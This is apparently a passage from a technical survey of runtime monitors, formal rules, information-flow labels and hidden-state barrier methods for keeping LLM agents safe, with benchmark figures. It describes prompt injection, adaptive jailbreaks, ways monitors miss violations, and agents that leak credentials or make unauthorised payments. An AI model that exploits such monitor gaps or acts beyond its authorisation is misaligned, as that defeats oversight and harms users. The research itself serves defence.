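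The guarantee for the whole trajectory thus comes from the monitor, while the plan is there to help the agent finish. With both, Claude Opus 4.6 completed far more tasks within the rules than with any of the alternatives that He and colleagues tested:

| Tasks | Soteria | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Airline (50) | 88.0% | 56.0% |
| Shop (114) | 90.4% | 46.5% |
| Toolathlon, with files and documents (43) | 18.6% | 11.6% |

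The alternatives included AgentSpec but not Agent-C, so the results do not show which of the two designs is better. He and colleagues also did not test the monitor without a plan, which would have shown how much the plan adds. On Toolathlon, obeying the rules still reduced the number of tasks completed, since Claude Opus 4.6 without a guard completed 30.2% of them if violations are ignored.

Soteria makes a new plan after each customer message, which raised the cost of an airline task from $0.32 to $0.80. On Toolathlon, where one plan is enough, Soteria cut the cost from $0.97 to $0.43.

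### Proving the guard or the workflow

VeriGuard, a system from Google, applies the proof to the guard. According to Dantas and colleagues, it generates a policy for the agent's behaviour, verifies that policy before deployment and then uses it to filter the agent's actions. The proof rules out one source of error, a mismatch between the guard's code and its specification. The drawback is that someone has to fix a finite policy in advance.

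Other tools verify the software framework around the model. Many agents run inside a fixed workflow, a graph that determines which tool or sub-agent can follow which. AgentProof, which Dantas and colleagues also review, extracts this graph from four common frameworks and checks all its paths before deployment. Of 18 workflows, 27% had structural defects and 55% violated a policy on human approval. The check takes less than a second for graphs of up to 5,000 nodes, but it cannot cover an agent that generates its next steps as it runs.

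### Contracts and unfinished obligations

A rule can also fail because something outside the agent goes wrong. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) therefore splits each requirement into an assumption about the environment and a guarantee by the agent. For refunds, the assumption might be that the policy service supplies valid authorisation data, and the guarantee might be that the agent never refunds more than the authorised amount. If the service fails, the monitor records a failed assumption rather than a violation by the agent.

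ContrAgent compiles each contract into a finite automaton before the run, so it checks a call by moving from one state to the next. Agent-C instead solves a formula about the whole trace for each call. To keep the automaton finite, ContrAgent reduces each call to a fixed list of yes-or-no tests, such as whether an argument matches a stored value or whether a count exceeds a limit.

The same automaton can block calls during a run and grade recorded runs afterwards. Xiao and colleagues prove that the two verdicts agree if the assumption holds and the guarantee is a safety property. The verdicts can differ for a liveness requirement such as "every request gets a response", because the monitor blocks nothing while a response is pending, but the recorded run fails if the session ends without one.

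On Toolathlon, an agent that writes a file must later read it back. Soteria checks in advance that every successful path of the plan includes this step, and it checks at the end of the run whether the agent read the file. These checks make the agent more likely to read the file back but cannot force it to.

### General rules on recorded attacks

Rules written for one shop or airline can refer to its own data and procedures. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested how far general rules go without such knowledge. Each of their five rules requires an earlier approval for one type of risky action: deleting things, switching off protections, paying, sending data out, and operating or reconfiguring devices. They applied the rules to recorded runs from three security benchmarks:

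| Benchmark | Attacks or unsafe runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (instructions planted in what the agent reads) | 70.1% | 29.3% |
| STAC (attacks spread over several calls) | 71.8% | none in the benchmark |
| R-Judge (records labelled safe or unsafe) | 23.6% | 16.3% |

The AgentDojo runs contain no approvals, so the rules flagged every action of a risky type. Legitimate tasks often include such actions. In the banking tasks, the full set of rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs.

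Rules that used more of the history raised fewer false alarms. The general payment rule, applied alone to the banking tasks, flagged 79.2% of attacks and 44.0% of harmless runs. When Kekatos and colleagues limited it to payees that had never appeared in the account's records, the figures fell to 70.0% and 24.0%. Limiting the email rule to unknown recipients reduced false alarms from 15.2% to 10.9% and detection from 42.5% to 39.2%. The false-alarm rates are uncertain because there were only 25 harmless banking runs and 46 harmless email runs. Even the lower rates would be too high for a guard that blocks actions automatically.

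These rates measure how well a few general rules separate attacks from ordinary work, so they are compatible with Agent-C's perfect score, which measures whether runs obeyed a given policy.

### What the guarantee rests on

A solver enforces the formula it receives, even if the formula differs from the policy. The shop's policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The rule that Kamath and colleagues print tests for an existing gift card only by checking whether the payment identifier contains the text "gift_card". It would therefore also allow a refund to someone else's gift card, unless another rule or the tool itself prevents this.

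Careful review does not remove all such errors. For Soteria, a language model drafted the rules, and He and colleagues checked them against each policy, clause by clause. The final sets had only 24 to 41 rules per benchmark, but when the team audited its results, it still found some rules encoded wrongly and others missing.

The rules also depend on accurate information. Agent-C assumes that its read-only functions report the database's contents correctly and that no other process changes the data in the meantime. If a warehouse ships an order just after the solver has approved its cancellation, the approval is based on outdated information. Some entries in the trace are also reliable only if the model records events accurately. Before changing an order, the agent must obtain the customer's consent and record it by calling a tool named "action_confirmed". The rule requires this call to be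 in the trace but doesn't verify that the customer agreed.

Finally, the guarantee covers only harms that the rules address. Anyone who knows a customer's email address can pass the shop's identity check and then read that customer's orders without the agent breaking the rule. The rules also apply only to tool calls, not to what the agent writes, so the agent could tell a customer that a refund is on its way when it has not issued one.

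### Can a language model write the rules?

Writing formal rules takes expertise, so Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the shop's policy. The prompt contained the policy, the list of tools, a worked example and the database facts that rules may use. They then ran Qwen3-8B on the ordinary shop tasks with these rules. Qwen3-8B followed the policy in every run and completed 42.1% of the tasks, the same results as with the handwritten rules.

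Dantas and colleagues are much less optimistic. They call translation the field's bottleneck and cite a benchmark on which GPT-4o without examples got the meaning right in only 24.8% of translations, and the best fine-tuned model in 34.2%. The errors are easy to miss, because 96.1% of GPT-4o's translations were syntactically valid.

However, that benchmark tests translation into PDDL, a language for describing planning problems, rather than into rules about the order of calls. GPT-4o is also much older than Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the figures as very low. They report that over 90% of translations into temporal logic, which is closer to Agent-C's rules, are syntactically valid, but that no study has shown a semantic error rate below 10% for open-ended tasks. If each of 24 rules independently had a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all of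 them were right would be only 8%.

The two tests also use very different standards. A translation passes the PDDL benchmark only if it is equivalent to a reference answer. In Kamath and colleagues' test, the agent only has to do well on 115 ordinary tasks, so a faulty rule passes if none of them exposes the fault.

One of the machine-written rules that Kamath and colleagues print appears to be too permissive. The handwritten rule lets the agent read a customer's profile only if it belongs to the user the agent has identified. Claude Sonnet 4.5's version requires only that the agent has identified some user, so a customer could identify himself truthfully and then ask for a stranger's profile. Kamath and colleagues describe both versions as correct. The simulated customers in the ordinary tasks have no reason to make such a request, and the paper reports no results for the machine-written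 rules on the tasks designed to provoke violations.

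## Actions that are harmless alone and harmful together

Reading an internal file is usually harmless, and so is sending an email. But an agent that reads a file of credentials, such as passwords, and then emails someone outside the company may have leaked them. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SAFETYDRIFT*, call this pattern safety drift. By their definition, a trajectory with actions a₁, …, a_T drifts if

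safe(aₜ | contextₜ) = true for every t

and the trajectory as a whole still violates a safety property.

Everything here depends on how much the context includes. Dhodapkar and Pishori mean only the action's immediate context. If the context were the full prefix, the email would already count as unsafe at the step where the agent sends it, because the prefix shows that the agent has read credentials. The same holds for every safety property, since each violation becomes certain at some particular step. Drift is therefore a problem of memory, and a check on single steps can prevent it if the check remembers enough. (Hyperproperties are different, because no memory of a single run is enough for them.)

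### What a monitor has to remember

A rule might forbid an agent from emailing outsiders after reading credentials. As with Schneider's rule about files and messages, a check that sees only the current action gives the same result whether or not the agent has read credentials. Storing one bit that records whether it has done so is enough to distinguish the two cases.

Other rules need more memory. A monitor has to distinguish two prefixes if some continuation is allowed after one and forbidden after the other. Otherwise it can treat them alike. A limit of five refunds therefore takes six states, one for each count from zero to five. Suppose an agent helps managers with ten draft staff reviews and must not email any employee whose review it has read. The monitor has to record which reviews the agent has read, which takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, or ten bits.

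### Forecasting a violation

Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor tries to raise the alarm before the violation. It keeps track of three things:

- the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, on a scale of five levels from none to credentials
- the most powerful type of tool it has used, from reading files to using the network
- whether its actions are fully, partly or not at all reversible.

The first two can only rise. Twelve rules sort the 60 combinations into five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. Reading credentials puts a run at "elevated", and an irreversible network action after that moves it to "violated", where it stays.

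The method then treats the risk level as a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its current one. Claude Sonnet carried out 40 simulated tasks about nine times each, which gave 357 runs. Dhodapkar and Pishori used 285 of them to count how often each level followed each other level. From "mild", a run stayed put 74% of the time, rose to "elevated" 13% of the time and went straight to "violated" 13% of the time. From "elevated", it went to "violated" 7% of the time. The chance that a run at "mild" violates the rule within two steps is therefore

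0.13 + 0.74 · 0.13 + 0.13 · 0.07 ≈ 0.24

For h steps, the answer is an entry in the h-th power of the matrix of transition probabilities. The monitor uses a separate matrix for each of four kinds of task and raises an alarm when the probability passes a threshold. On the 72 remaining runs, it gave an average of 3.7 steps' warning:

| Monitor | Violating runs flagged | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
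| Keywords for risky tools | 44.7% | 55.9% |
| Claude Haiku, seeing one action | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| Claude Haiku, also seeing the three latest actions | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| Markov forecast | 94.7% | 11.8% |

A short window of recent actions was a poor substitute for a lasting record. It helped Claude Haiku find slightly more violations, but it also produced more false alarms. The runs averaged eight steps, so a file read near the start could be outside the window by the time of the email.

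In this experiment, the kind of task alone predicts violations very well. All 100 research and communication runs ended in a violation, as did 80 of 100 data-handling runs, compared with 4 of 90 in system administration and 2 of 67 in debugging. Flagging every run of the first two kinds, whatever the agent did, would have caught 180 of the 186 violating runs (97%) and wrongly flagged 20 of the 171 safe ones (12%). The experiment therefore gives little evidence that the forecast detects anything beyond the kind of task. The experiment also split the data by run rather than by task, so the same tasks probably appeared in both training and testing.

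The definition of a violation is also crude. The labels depend on which tools and files the agent used, so an agent that read customer records and emailed a properly cleaned summary counts as having leaked them. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may inflate the violation rate in communication tasks.

They also derive that every agent left unsupervised will eventually commit a violation. This follows from the design of the chain, which can reach "violated" from every level and has no state for finishing the task. They accept that the risk within a normal task length is what matters in practice.

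A monitor that can block actions may not need a forecast. With the same record and twelve rules, it could block the forbidden email when the agent proposes it. This would stop every violation, as the experiment defines it, without a false alarm. A forecast is more useful when a person needs time to step in, or when the agent could still do the task without opening the sensitive file.

### Information-flow labels

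Information-flow control generalizes the remembered bit to a label, which it attaches to each piece of data, copies to everything derived from that data, and checks before any action that matters. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Fides, a system for language-model agents built on this principle.

The labels need to be ordered by restrictiveness, and they need a rule for combining them. The join of two labels is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. For example, the join of public and secret is secret. A conversation's label is the join of the labels of everything in it, so if public and secret are the only labels, the conversation's label is equivalent to the single bit.

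A richer label lists the people who may read the data. If Ann, Ben and Cem may read one document and Ben, Cem and Dina another, then only Ben and Cem may read a text based on both. Before the agent sends an email, the monitor checks that every recipient is on the combined list. In the staff review example, each review's list leaves out the employee concerned, so the combined list contains exactly the ten bits the monitor needs.

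Fides also labels data as trusted or untrusted, because text from a web page or a stranger's email may contain instructions meant to hijack the agent. Once untrusted text has influenced the conversation, Fides blocks the agent from taking consequential actions such as payments.

The guarantee covers only data that the agent passes on directly. An observer could still infer a secret from the agent's choice of tools, just as the calendar assistant's choice of slot revealed why another slot was busy. Costa and colleagues considered a rule that would also prevent such inferences, but it would essentially ban every publicly visible action after the agent has read a secret.

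### What the labels block

Labels in a language-model agent tend to spread to everything. According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), nobody can yet trace which inputs shaped a model's output, so the output has to take the labels of every input.

Suppose an agent makes 20 tool calls, one of which reads a secret at a random point in the run. If the label never clears, it covers an average of 10.5 calls (53%), including the one that reads the secret. With four such calls among the 20, the average is 84%. A strict policy may then block many actions that have nothing to do with the secret.

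Costa and colleagues measured the cost on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o and no attacks. The table shows the share of tasks completed by an ordinary agent, by the same agent with one label for its whole conversation, and by Fides:

| Tasks | No checks | One label for the conversation | Fides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
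| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The checks stopped every planted instruction that would have broken the policy, whereas 152 succeeded against the ordinary agent. The label for untrusted data caused much of the drop in completed tasks. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow what it says, which the policy forbids. Travel tasks were affected less because the policy allowed many of their tools even after the agent had read untrusted text.

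Fides recovers some of this work by keeping labelled data out of the conversation. When a tool returns data that would raise the label, Fides stores it and gives the model only a variable name. The model can pass that name to another tool without seeing the data. If the model needs information from the data, it can query a second model that has no tools. For example, to add a meeting that someone may have requested by email, the main model needs only a yes or no on whether the email requests a meeting. The second model extracts the date and the guests, which go directly to the calendar tool.

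GPT-4o sometimes confused the variable names, which partly explains the poor result on travel. With the reasoning model o1, Fides's average lead over the single-label agent grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Both models are old, so a current one might lose less work to such mistakes, but it would still lose as much to the policy itself.

Another option is to divide the work among several agents, each with its own label. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulates this without a language model. Fewer calls fell under the sensitive label when there were more agents, when agents could contact one another directly, and when a few agents held all the sensitive tools. With five agents and four sensitive calls out of 20, the share of calls under the label was about 5 percentage points higher when messages went through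 a central agent than when agents were linked directly. But direct links between all agents quickly become hard to monitor, since 5 agents have 10 links and 20 have 190.

Even the best arrangement left many calls under a sensitive label, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need declassification, a controlled way to lower a label. They counted every call made under a sensitive label, though a real policy might block only some of them.

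Sending out sensitive data is sometimes legitimate. For example, an agent that deploys software may have to send a secret key to the deployment server, and nowhere else. *SafeFlow* (2026) uses seven labels, including ones for reading sensitive data, accessing credentials and sending data outside. It blocks protected data from leaving, and allows other risky actions only if the task requires them and the target is authorised. A model's explanation of why an action is acceptable cannot clear a label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests human approval, signed sources, and labels that estimate how much of the original information an output still carries. Each of these replaces a mechanical rule with a judgement that can be wrong. More precise tracking avoids some of these judgements, but *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) warns that current methods can be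 too slow for agents that must respond quickly.

### Monitors that learn to judge trajectories

Labels and ordering rules, including those that a solver checks, cover only harms that someone has foreseen. *Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile an invoice. The agent pays the right vendor the right amount, but the user authorised only a review. No single message looks harmful. A monitor trained on examples might catch such cases without a rule for each.

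General-purpose models and off-the-shelf guards are not good at telling unsafe runs from harmless ones. In *TraceSafe*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) took successful runs and changed one step in each to introduce one of 12 faults, such as a leaked key or a call that does not fit its tool's description. They tested 13 general models and 7 specialised guards on more than 1,000 such runs. When the prompt defined the risks and asked whether a run was safe or unsafe, the best model, gpt-oss-120b, flagged 69% of the unsafe runs and passed 57% of the harmless ones. Its average was 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. Most general models flagged nearly everything, while several specialised guards missed most of the unsafe runs.

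Accuracy depended heavily on which answers the model could choose from. Qwen3-14B judged only 10% of harmless runs safe when it had to answer "safe" or "unsafe". When it had to choose between "harmless" and four types of risk, it correctly classified 84% of the harmless runs and 83% of the unsafe ones. But the same change made GPT-5 mini miss most of the unsafe runs.

Accuracy was higher on runs of 15 or more steps than on runs of about five. This is encouraging, but each test run stops at the altered step, so the benchmark mostly measures whether a monitor can compare one call with its context. That is easier than noticing harm that builds up over many steps.

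Jiao and Anderson found that models' internal states contain more information about unsafe tool use than their verdicts do. They used pairs of TraceSafe runs with identical messages and actions that differed only in the description of the called tool. Three guard models gave the unsafe run the higher risk score no more often than chance. But a simple linear measure of internal states ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly for the guards and up to 98% for general models.

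Their monitor, TACIT, therefore reads those states directly. It passes the whole trajectory through an unmodified model once and takes a vector x of internal activations from one layer. It then computes

P(unsafe) = σ(u · x + c)

where training sets u and c, and σ turns any number into a probability. A refined version combines several layers. Across six benchmarks, the refined version had a mean macro-F1 of 86.2, compared with 62.3 for the best open guard model. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of true cases found, and macro-F1 averages it over the safe and unsafe classes.)

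Most of that gain comes from the training data. TACIT was trained on other runs from the same six benchmarks, while the guards were used as released. When Jiao and Anderson fine-tuned the whole underlying model on the same data, it scored about 84.2, only 2 points below TACIT. Reading internal states is mainly more efficient, since it requires training far fewer parameters and takes 40 milliseconds to produce a verdict.

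On benchmarks left out of training, TACIT's mean fell to 65.7, compared with 61.1 for the best guard. It scored 89.4 on R-Judge but only 48.3 on TraceSafe. Each benchmark defines "unsafe" differently, so part of the drop may come from those differences. A company with its own policy would face the same difficulty and should expect a mean closer to 65.7 than to 86.2 unless it can label its own runs.

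Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Reassembling Distributed Risk*, use the trajectory to change what the agent does next. Before each action, their system, ReDiR, compresses the history into eight vectors and feeds them to the agent's model. They collected the model's safe responses to openly stated harmful tasks, then trained ReDiR to elicit the same responses when the harmful aim emerges only over several turns. Across three small open-weight models, the share of harmful tasks completed fell from 48–66% to 0–8%. It stayed below 7% with eight sets of tools not used in training.

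ReDiR did less well on AgentDojo, where attacks come from planted instructions. With Qwen3.5-9B, the share of attacks that succeeded fell only from 20.7% to 13.1%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed rose from 83.5% to 88.7%. MAGE, a monitor that keeps a separate safety record, cut successful attacks to 1.2% but completed only 69.1% of ordinary tasks. ReDiR also needs access to the model's internals and produces no separate verdict that an operator could inspect.

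### How much should a monitor remember?

False alarms limit what a learned monitor can do, because most runs are harmless. Suppose 1 run in 100 is unsafe, and a monitor matches Qwen3-14B's best result on TraceSafe. In 10,000 runs, it would raise about 83 correct alarms and 1,590 false ones, so only one alarm in twenty would be correct. Checking every step makes false alarms more likely. If each check had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 39% of harmless 50-step runs would trigger at least one.

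The time and computation needed for checking also vary widely. Looking up a forecast in Dhodapkar and Pishori's system takes less than 0.001 milliseconds, while asking Claude Haiku took about 600 milliseconds per step. A monitor that rereads the whole history before each of 100 equally long steps processes about 50 times as much text as one that reads it once at the end, unless it can reuse earlier computation. However, a monitor that reads only at the end can't stop an email that has already been sent.

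*Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) proves that a monitor that resets after each run has equal detection and false-alarm rates, whatever its capacity, if everything it sees within single runs looks the same with and without an attack. This is an argument for memory that lasts across runs, but such memory also preserves mistakes. If each run has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless user and flags are never cleared, 63% of harmless users would have a false flag after 100 runs.

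Privacy is another reason to limit how long a monitor keeps its records, though it matters much less for labels than for transcripts. The one-bit label "has read a secret" reveals very little, whereas a transcript may contain the secret itself, along with the user's messages and other people's data. If a monitor stores transcripts to compare them later, an intruder has one more place to find all this. An operator could keep a few labels from run to run and delete the transcripts soon after each run, but could then connect only events that someone had thought to label.

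## Barrier functions and stability in a model's hidden states

Monitors such as TACIT read a model's hidden states, which are the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token, and estimate whether a run is unsafe. Control theory, which engineers use to keep aircraft and robots on course, provides conditions on individual steps that keep the whole trajectory within known limits if they hold at every step. Researchers have recently applied these conditions to language models. The proofs are sound, but they cover simplified models or learned scores, and a good score does not ensure that the text is safe.

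### When small deviations die out

Suppose a system starts exactly on its planned course. If each step multiplies the existing deviation by at most L and adds a new error of at most d, the deviation after n steps is at most

d · (1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹)

For L = 0.9, this sum stays below 10d however long the run is. For L = 1, it is nd, the same linear growth as in the union bound. For L = 1.1, it passes 1,000d within 50 steps. A system with L below 1 is contracting, meaning it shrinks old errors fast enough to offset new ones.

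Often L is below 1 only near the planned course, so the stability is local. If L = 0.9 holds only for deviations up to 1, the argument works only for d up to 0.1, because larger errors could push the system out of the region where deviations shrink.

Stability is not always good, since a language model stuck in a repetition loop is very stable. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, compares such a loop to a well that deepens while the text stays in it. In GPT-2 and Pythia, two older model families, coherent text appeared only in a narrow range of temperatures between repetition and incoherence, and for some prompts no temperature produced it.

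### One changed token

The sum above assumes that a small change in one state causes a small change in the next. Text generation breaks this assumption because the program must pick one token at each step, and that token becomes part of every later prefix.

In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) measured the effect in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, using greedy decoding. They slightly changed the numbers that represent the prompt and compared the resulting runs. At first both runs produced the same tokens, and the distance between their hidden states sometimes shrank. Then one token differed, and the runs quickly separated. About 90% of the pairs followed this pattern.

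Jaca and colleagues also limited how many recent tokens the model could use. The runs split almost at once with very short windows and later with long ones. At some lengths in between, they never split. The altered prompt dropped out of the window before it had changed a token, so the error disappeared only because the whole prompt did.

The amount of drift in the hidden states poorly predicts when a token will change. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran six models in two 16-bit number formats. Depending on the model and test, 49% to 100% of prompts produced different texts in the two formats. Rounding errors built up in the hidden states on every prompt, but tokens changed mainly where the top candidates were nearly tied, as in the tests of speculative decoding.

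A different text can still have the property that matters. With Qwen2.5-3B, the two formats produced identical text for only 26% of programming problems, but the programs had the same test outcome for 98%. On grade-school mathematics, however, 19% of the answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. Texts can also match again after they diverge. In *Text Speeding Itself Up* (2026), 161 of 2,700 texts written with speculative decoding differed from the texts produced by ordinary greedy decoding, and two thirds of these later shared a run of eight tokens with the greedy version.

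Hidden states can diverge even while the words stay the same. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) studied a version of Qwen2.5-0.5B that received a blend of likely next tokens at each step instead of a single one. In one case, small differences between hidden states grew by about 10% per step, as with L = 1.1, yet the most probable token kept cycling through the same seven. A bound on the distance between hidden states is therefore not a bound on differences in the text.

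### From a barrier condition to a trajectory

Barrier functions offer another approach, which does not require two runs to stay close. A barrier function h assigns each state x a number that is positive if the state is safe, and the condition limits how fast this number may fall. Suppose every step keeps at least 80% of it:

h(xₜ₊₁) ≥ 0.8 · h(xₜ)

If a run starts at h = 1, then after ten steps h is still at least 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107. The bound approaches zero but never reaches it, so the run stays safe at any length. The proof is by induction over steps, as for Agent-C's ordering rules.

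A controller can enforce the condition only if some available action satisfies it. If every safe state has such an action, h is a control barrier function. The look-ahead mask for JSON uses a similar idea.

An error in the model of the system can destroy the guarantee. If each step can lose a further 0.05 that the designers did not account for, the condition becomes

h(xₜ₊₁) ≥ 0.8 · h(xₜ) − 0.05

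The bound then turns negative at the eighth step and is about −0.12 after ten. The run may still be safe, but the bound no longer guarantees it. Designers who know the size of the loss can compensate by requiring a predicted value of at least 0.8h + 0.05. This is demanding near the boundary. At h = 0.1, for example, the predicted value has to rise to at least 0.13.

### Barriers on words and on a prefix

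A control barrier function can also directly restrict the next-token probabilities, as in CBF-LLM (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2024). *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) describes such filters as removing undesirable words to keep the text within a limit such as a toxicity threshold. Under the 80% rule, if the text so far has a safety score of 0.5, the filter would remove every token that takes the score below 0.4.

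This method masks tokens using a score instead of a grammar. The filter may reach a point where no token passes, unless h is a true control barrier function. Computing the score from the text has the advantage of leaving no gap between the state and the text, so the guarantee is as reliable as the score.

*Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* (Silvestre, Abella and Tabuada, 2025) puts the barrier inside the network instead. As Singh, Singh and colleagues explain in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (2026), this method models a transformer as a system that changes continuously, with network depth treated as time. A classifier computes toxicity from the last token's state, but the controller can adjust only the first token's state. The adjustment reaches the last token through attention, so it affects how the toxicity score's rate of change itself changes, much as a car's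 pedals affect how its speed changes.

The main result is that the controller has enough influence for almost every choice of the network's weights. Singh and colleagues caution that the result holds at each state separately and doesn't show that any particular trained model meets this condition. Showing that requires checking the model over the whole region where it will operate.

Time in this proof represents depth, so the trajectory runs through the network's layers rather than along the text. The proof also omits sampling, where a small deviation can change which word is chosen.

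### Keeping a distance from the boundary

An ordinary barrier lets a state come arbitrarily close to the boundary, where a small error can push it across. Singh and colleagues therefore use a barrier Lyapunov function, a penalty that grows without limit as the state approaches a margin ε inside the safe region. One version is

V(h) = log(h / (h − ε))

For ε = 0.1, the penalty is 0.4 at h = 0.3, 0.7 at h = 0.2 and 2.4 at h = 0.11. When h is below a target clearance h_c, the controller has to reduce the penalty towards its value at h_c. Singh and colleagues prove that this gives a clearance floor:

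h(t) ≥ min(h(0), h_c)

If the target is 0.3, h never falls below 0.2 in a run that starts at 0.2, and never falls below 0.3 in a run that starts at 0.4. The proof also requires a condition on how h is changing at the start. If a run starts below the target, h must already be increasing.

The margin can compensate for errors in the classifier. If the controller uses a smooth approximation that is never off by more than 0.03, a margin of 0.1 on the approximation guarantees a margin of at least 0.07 on the original. To handle disturbances to the controller's own input, Singh and colleagues tighten the condition by the disturbances' largest possible effect, as the extra 0.05 did above.

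They tested the filter on a simulated transformer with two tokens and one attention head, using a margin of 0.1 and a target of 0.3:

| Result | Ordinary barrier | Barrier Lyapunov filter |
|---|---|---|
| Median closest approach to the boundary | 0.080 | 0.340 |
| Runs that crossed the boundary, no disturbance | 0% | 0% |
| Runs that crossed it, disturbance of up to 0.1 | 55% | 18% |
| Runs that crossed it, disturbance of up to 0.2 | 78% | 65% |
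| Typical size of the control input | 0.43 | 24.2 |

The new filter kept a larger distance but used about 56 times as much control. The theory places no limit on the input, so a real system with limited inputs could lose the guarantee. Even without disturbances, 1.3% of the runs violated the 0.1 margin that the theorem guarantees. Singh and colleagues suspect that the simulation's discrete time steps caused this, since the theorem assumes continuous control, but did not test this. They describe their guarantees as statements about the idealised model and the toxicity score, "not about the behaviour of a deployed LLM".

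### Steering real models

*Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) presents BarrierSteer, a method that applies barriers to existing language models. It learns a barrier b from the layer 20 hidden states of responses that a classifier or a person has labelled safe or unsafe. Every token of an unsafe response counts as unsafe, including harmless opening words, so b can learn early signs that a response will become unsafe.

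Let v be the change in the hidden state since the previous token. BarrierSteer looks for the change u closest to v that satisfies

∇b · u + αb ≥ 0

where ∇b is the direction in which b rises fastest and α sets the strength of steering. If v already satisfies the condition, nothing happens. Otherwise the smallest sufficient correction, for a single barrier, is

u = v − ((∇b · v + αb) / ‖∇b‖²) · ∇b

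The formula needs no search, so steering took 2.4 milliseconds per corrected token, compared with 191 for SaP, an earlier method that keeps hidden states within flat boundaries.

Tran and colleagues tested both methods on harmful requests that they had left out of training. The table shows how often attacks succeeded, in per cent:

| Model | Nine attacks, no steering | Nine attacks, SaP | Nine attacks, BarrierSteer | Adaptive attack, no steering | Adaptive attack, BarrierSteer |
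|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 70.0 | 53.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 | 23.9 | 0.8 | 74.0 | 19.6 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1 | 6.9 | 1.3 | 72.0 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 | 5.4 | 0.7 | 62.0 | 24.8 |

The nine attack methods had also supplied the training data. The adaptive attack was not part of that data and optimises its prompts against the defended model, so it is a better test of how well the barrier works against an unfamiliar attack. BarrierSteer reduced its success rate for all four models, but over half of these attacks still succeeded against Gemma.

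Steering hardly changed grade-school mathematics scores for three of the models, but it lowered Qwen2-1.5B's score from 24.9% to 13.0%. With stronger steering (α = 1 instead of 0.01), the adaptive attack succeeded against Qwen2-1.5B only 2.7% of the time, but the model refused 77% of harmless requests, up from 28% without steering.

Barriers can also be combined. Tran and colleagues trained one for each of 14 types of harm. A single barrier reduced Qwen2-1.5B's rate of harmful responses from 22.8% to 4.7% on average, and a smooth combination of all 14 reduced it to 0.9%.

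### A safe hidden state and safe text

Tran and colleagues state that BarrierSteer gives no strict worst-case guarantee for the generated text. One reason is that the barrier is learned to separate labelled examples, so an attacker can find harmful text whose hidden states lie on the safe side.

Another reason is that the proof assumes the controller fully determines how the hidden state moves. In the model, the correction affects the later layers and the choice of token, but the network then computes the next state from the new context. The formula uses the last change in the state as a local approximation of how the state evolves, and this approximation can fail when the correction changes the token.

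Because tokens are sampled, even a perfect barrier function on hidden states can't always predict whether the text will be safe. Suppose a model is about to state the dose of a medicine and has a 2% chance of sampling a dangerous number. The same hidden state leads to safe text the other 98% of the time, so classifying it as either safe or unsafe will be wrong for one of the outcomes.

Researchers can instead examine outputs directly. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, point out that nobody can verify assumptions such as a bound on L for a model they can only query. They estimate from samples which outputs a user can reach. If outputs fall into N categories, the chance of missing any given category with probability at least p in m independent samples is at most (1 − p)ᵐ. By the union bound, all such categories appear with probability at least 1 − δ if

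N · (1 − p)ᵐ ≤ δ

Their theorem also requires at least N samples. For ten categories and 95% confidence, 104 samples are enough to find every category whose probability is at least 5%, but lowering that threshold to 0.1% requires about 5,300. The result needs no assumptions about the network, but it applies only to the tested distribution of prompts, and rarer outputs can remain unseen.

### Which states lead to failure?

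A barrier needs a score that falls early enough for the controller to react. Backward reachability constructs such a score by starting from failures and finding the earlier states that lead to them. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) applies this to language models in a system called BRT-Align.

Let ℓ(z) be positive if the hidden state z is acceptable and zero or negative if it is a failure. The value of a state is the worst score still to come:

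V(zₜ) = min(ℓ(zₜ), V(zₜ₊₁))

If the scores ℓ along a run are 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2, the value V is −0.2 from the first state on. A monitor with access to V could detect the failure three steps before it happens, while one with access only to ℓ could not detect it until it happens.

Karnik and Bansal assume greedy decoding, which gives each full context a single continuation. With sampling, one would instead need to know the probability of failure, a problem that methods for learned Markov chains address. Karnik and Bansal also represent the state by the last token's hidden vector at one layer. This vector leaves out part of the context, so they can only estimate V. They train a small network to do this, using completed responses that an existing classifier has scored for offensive language.

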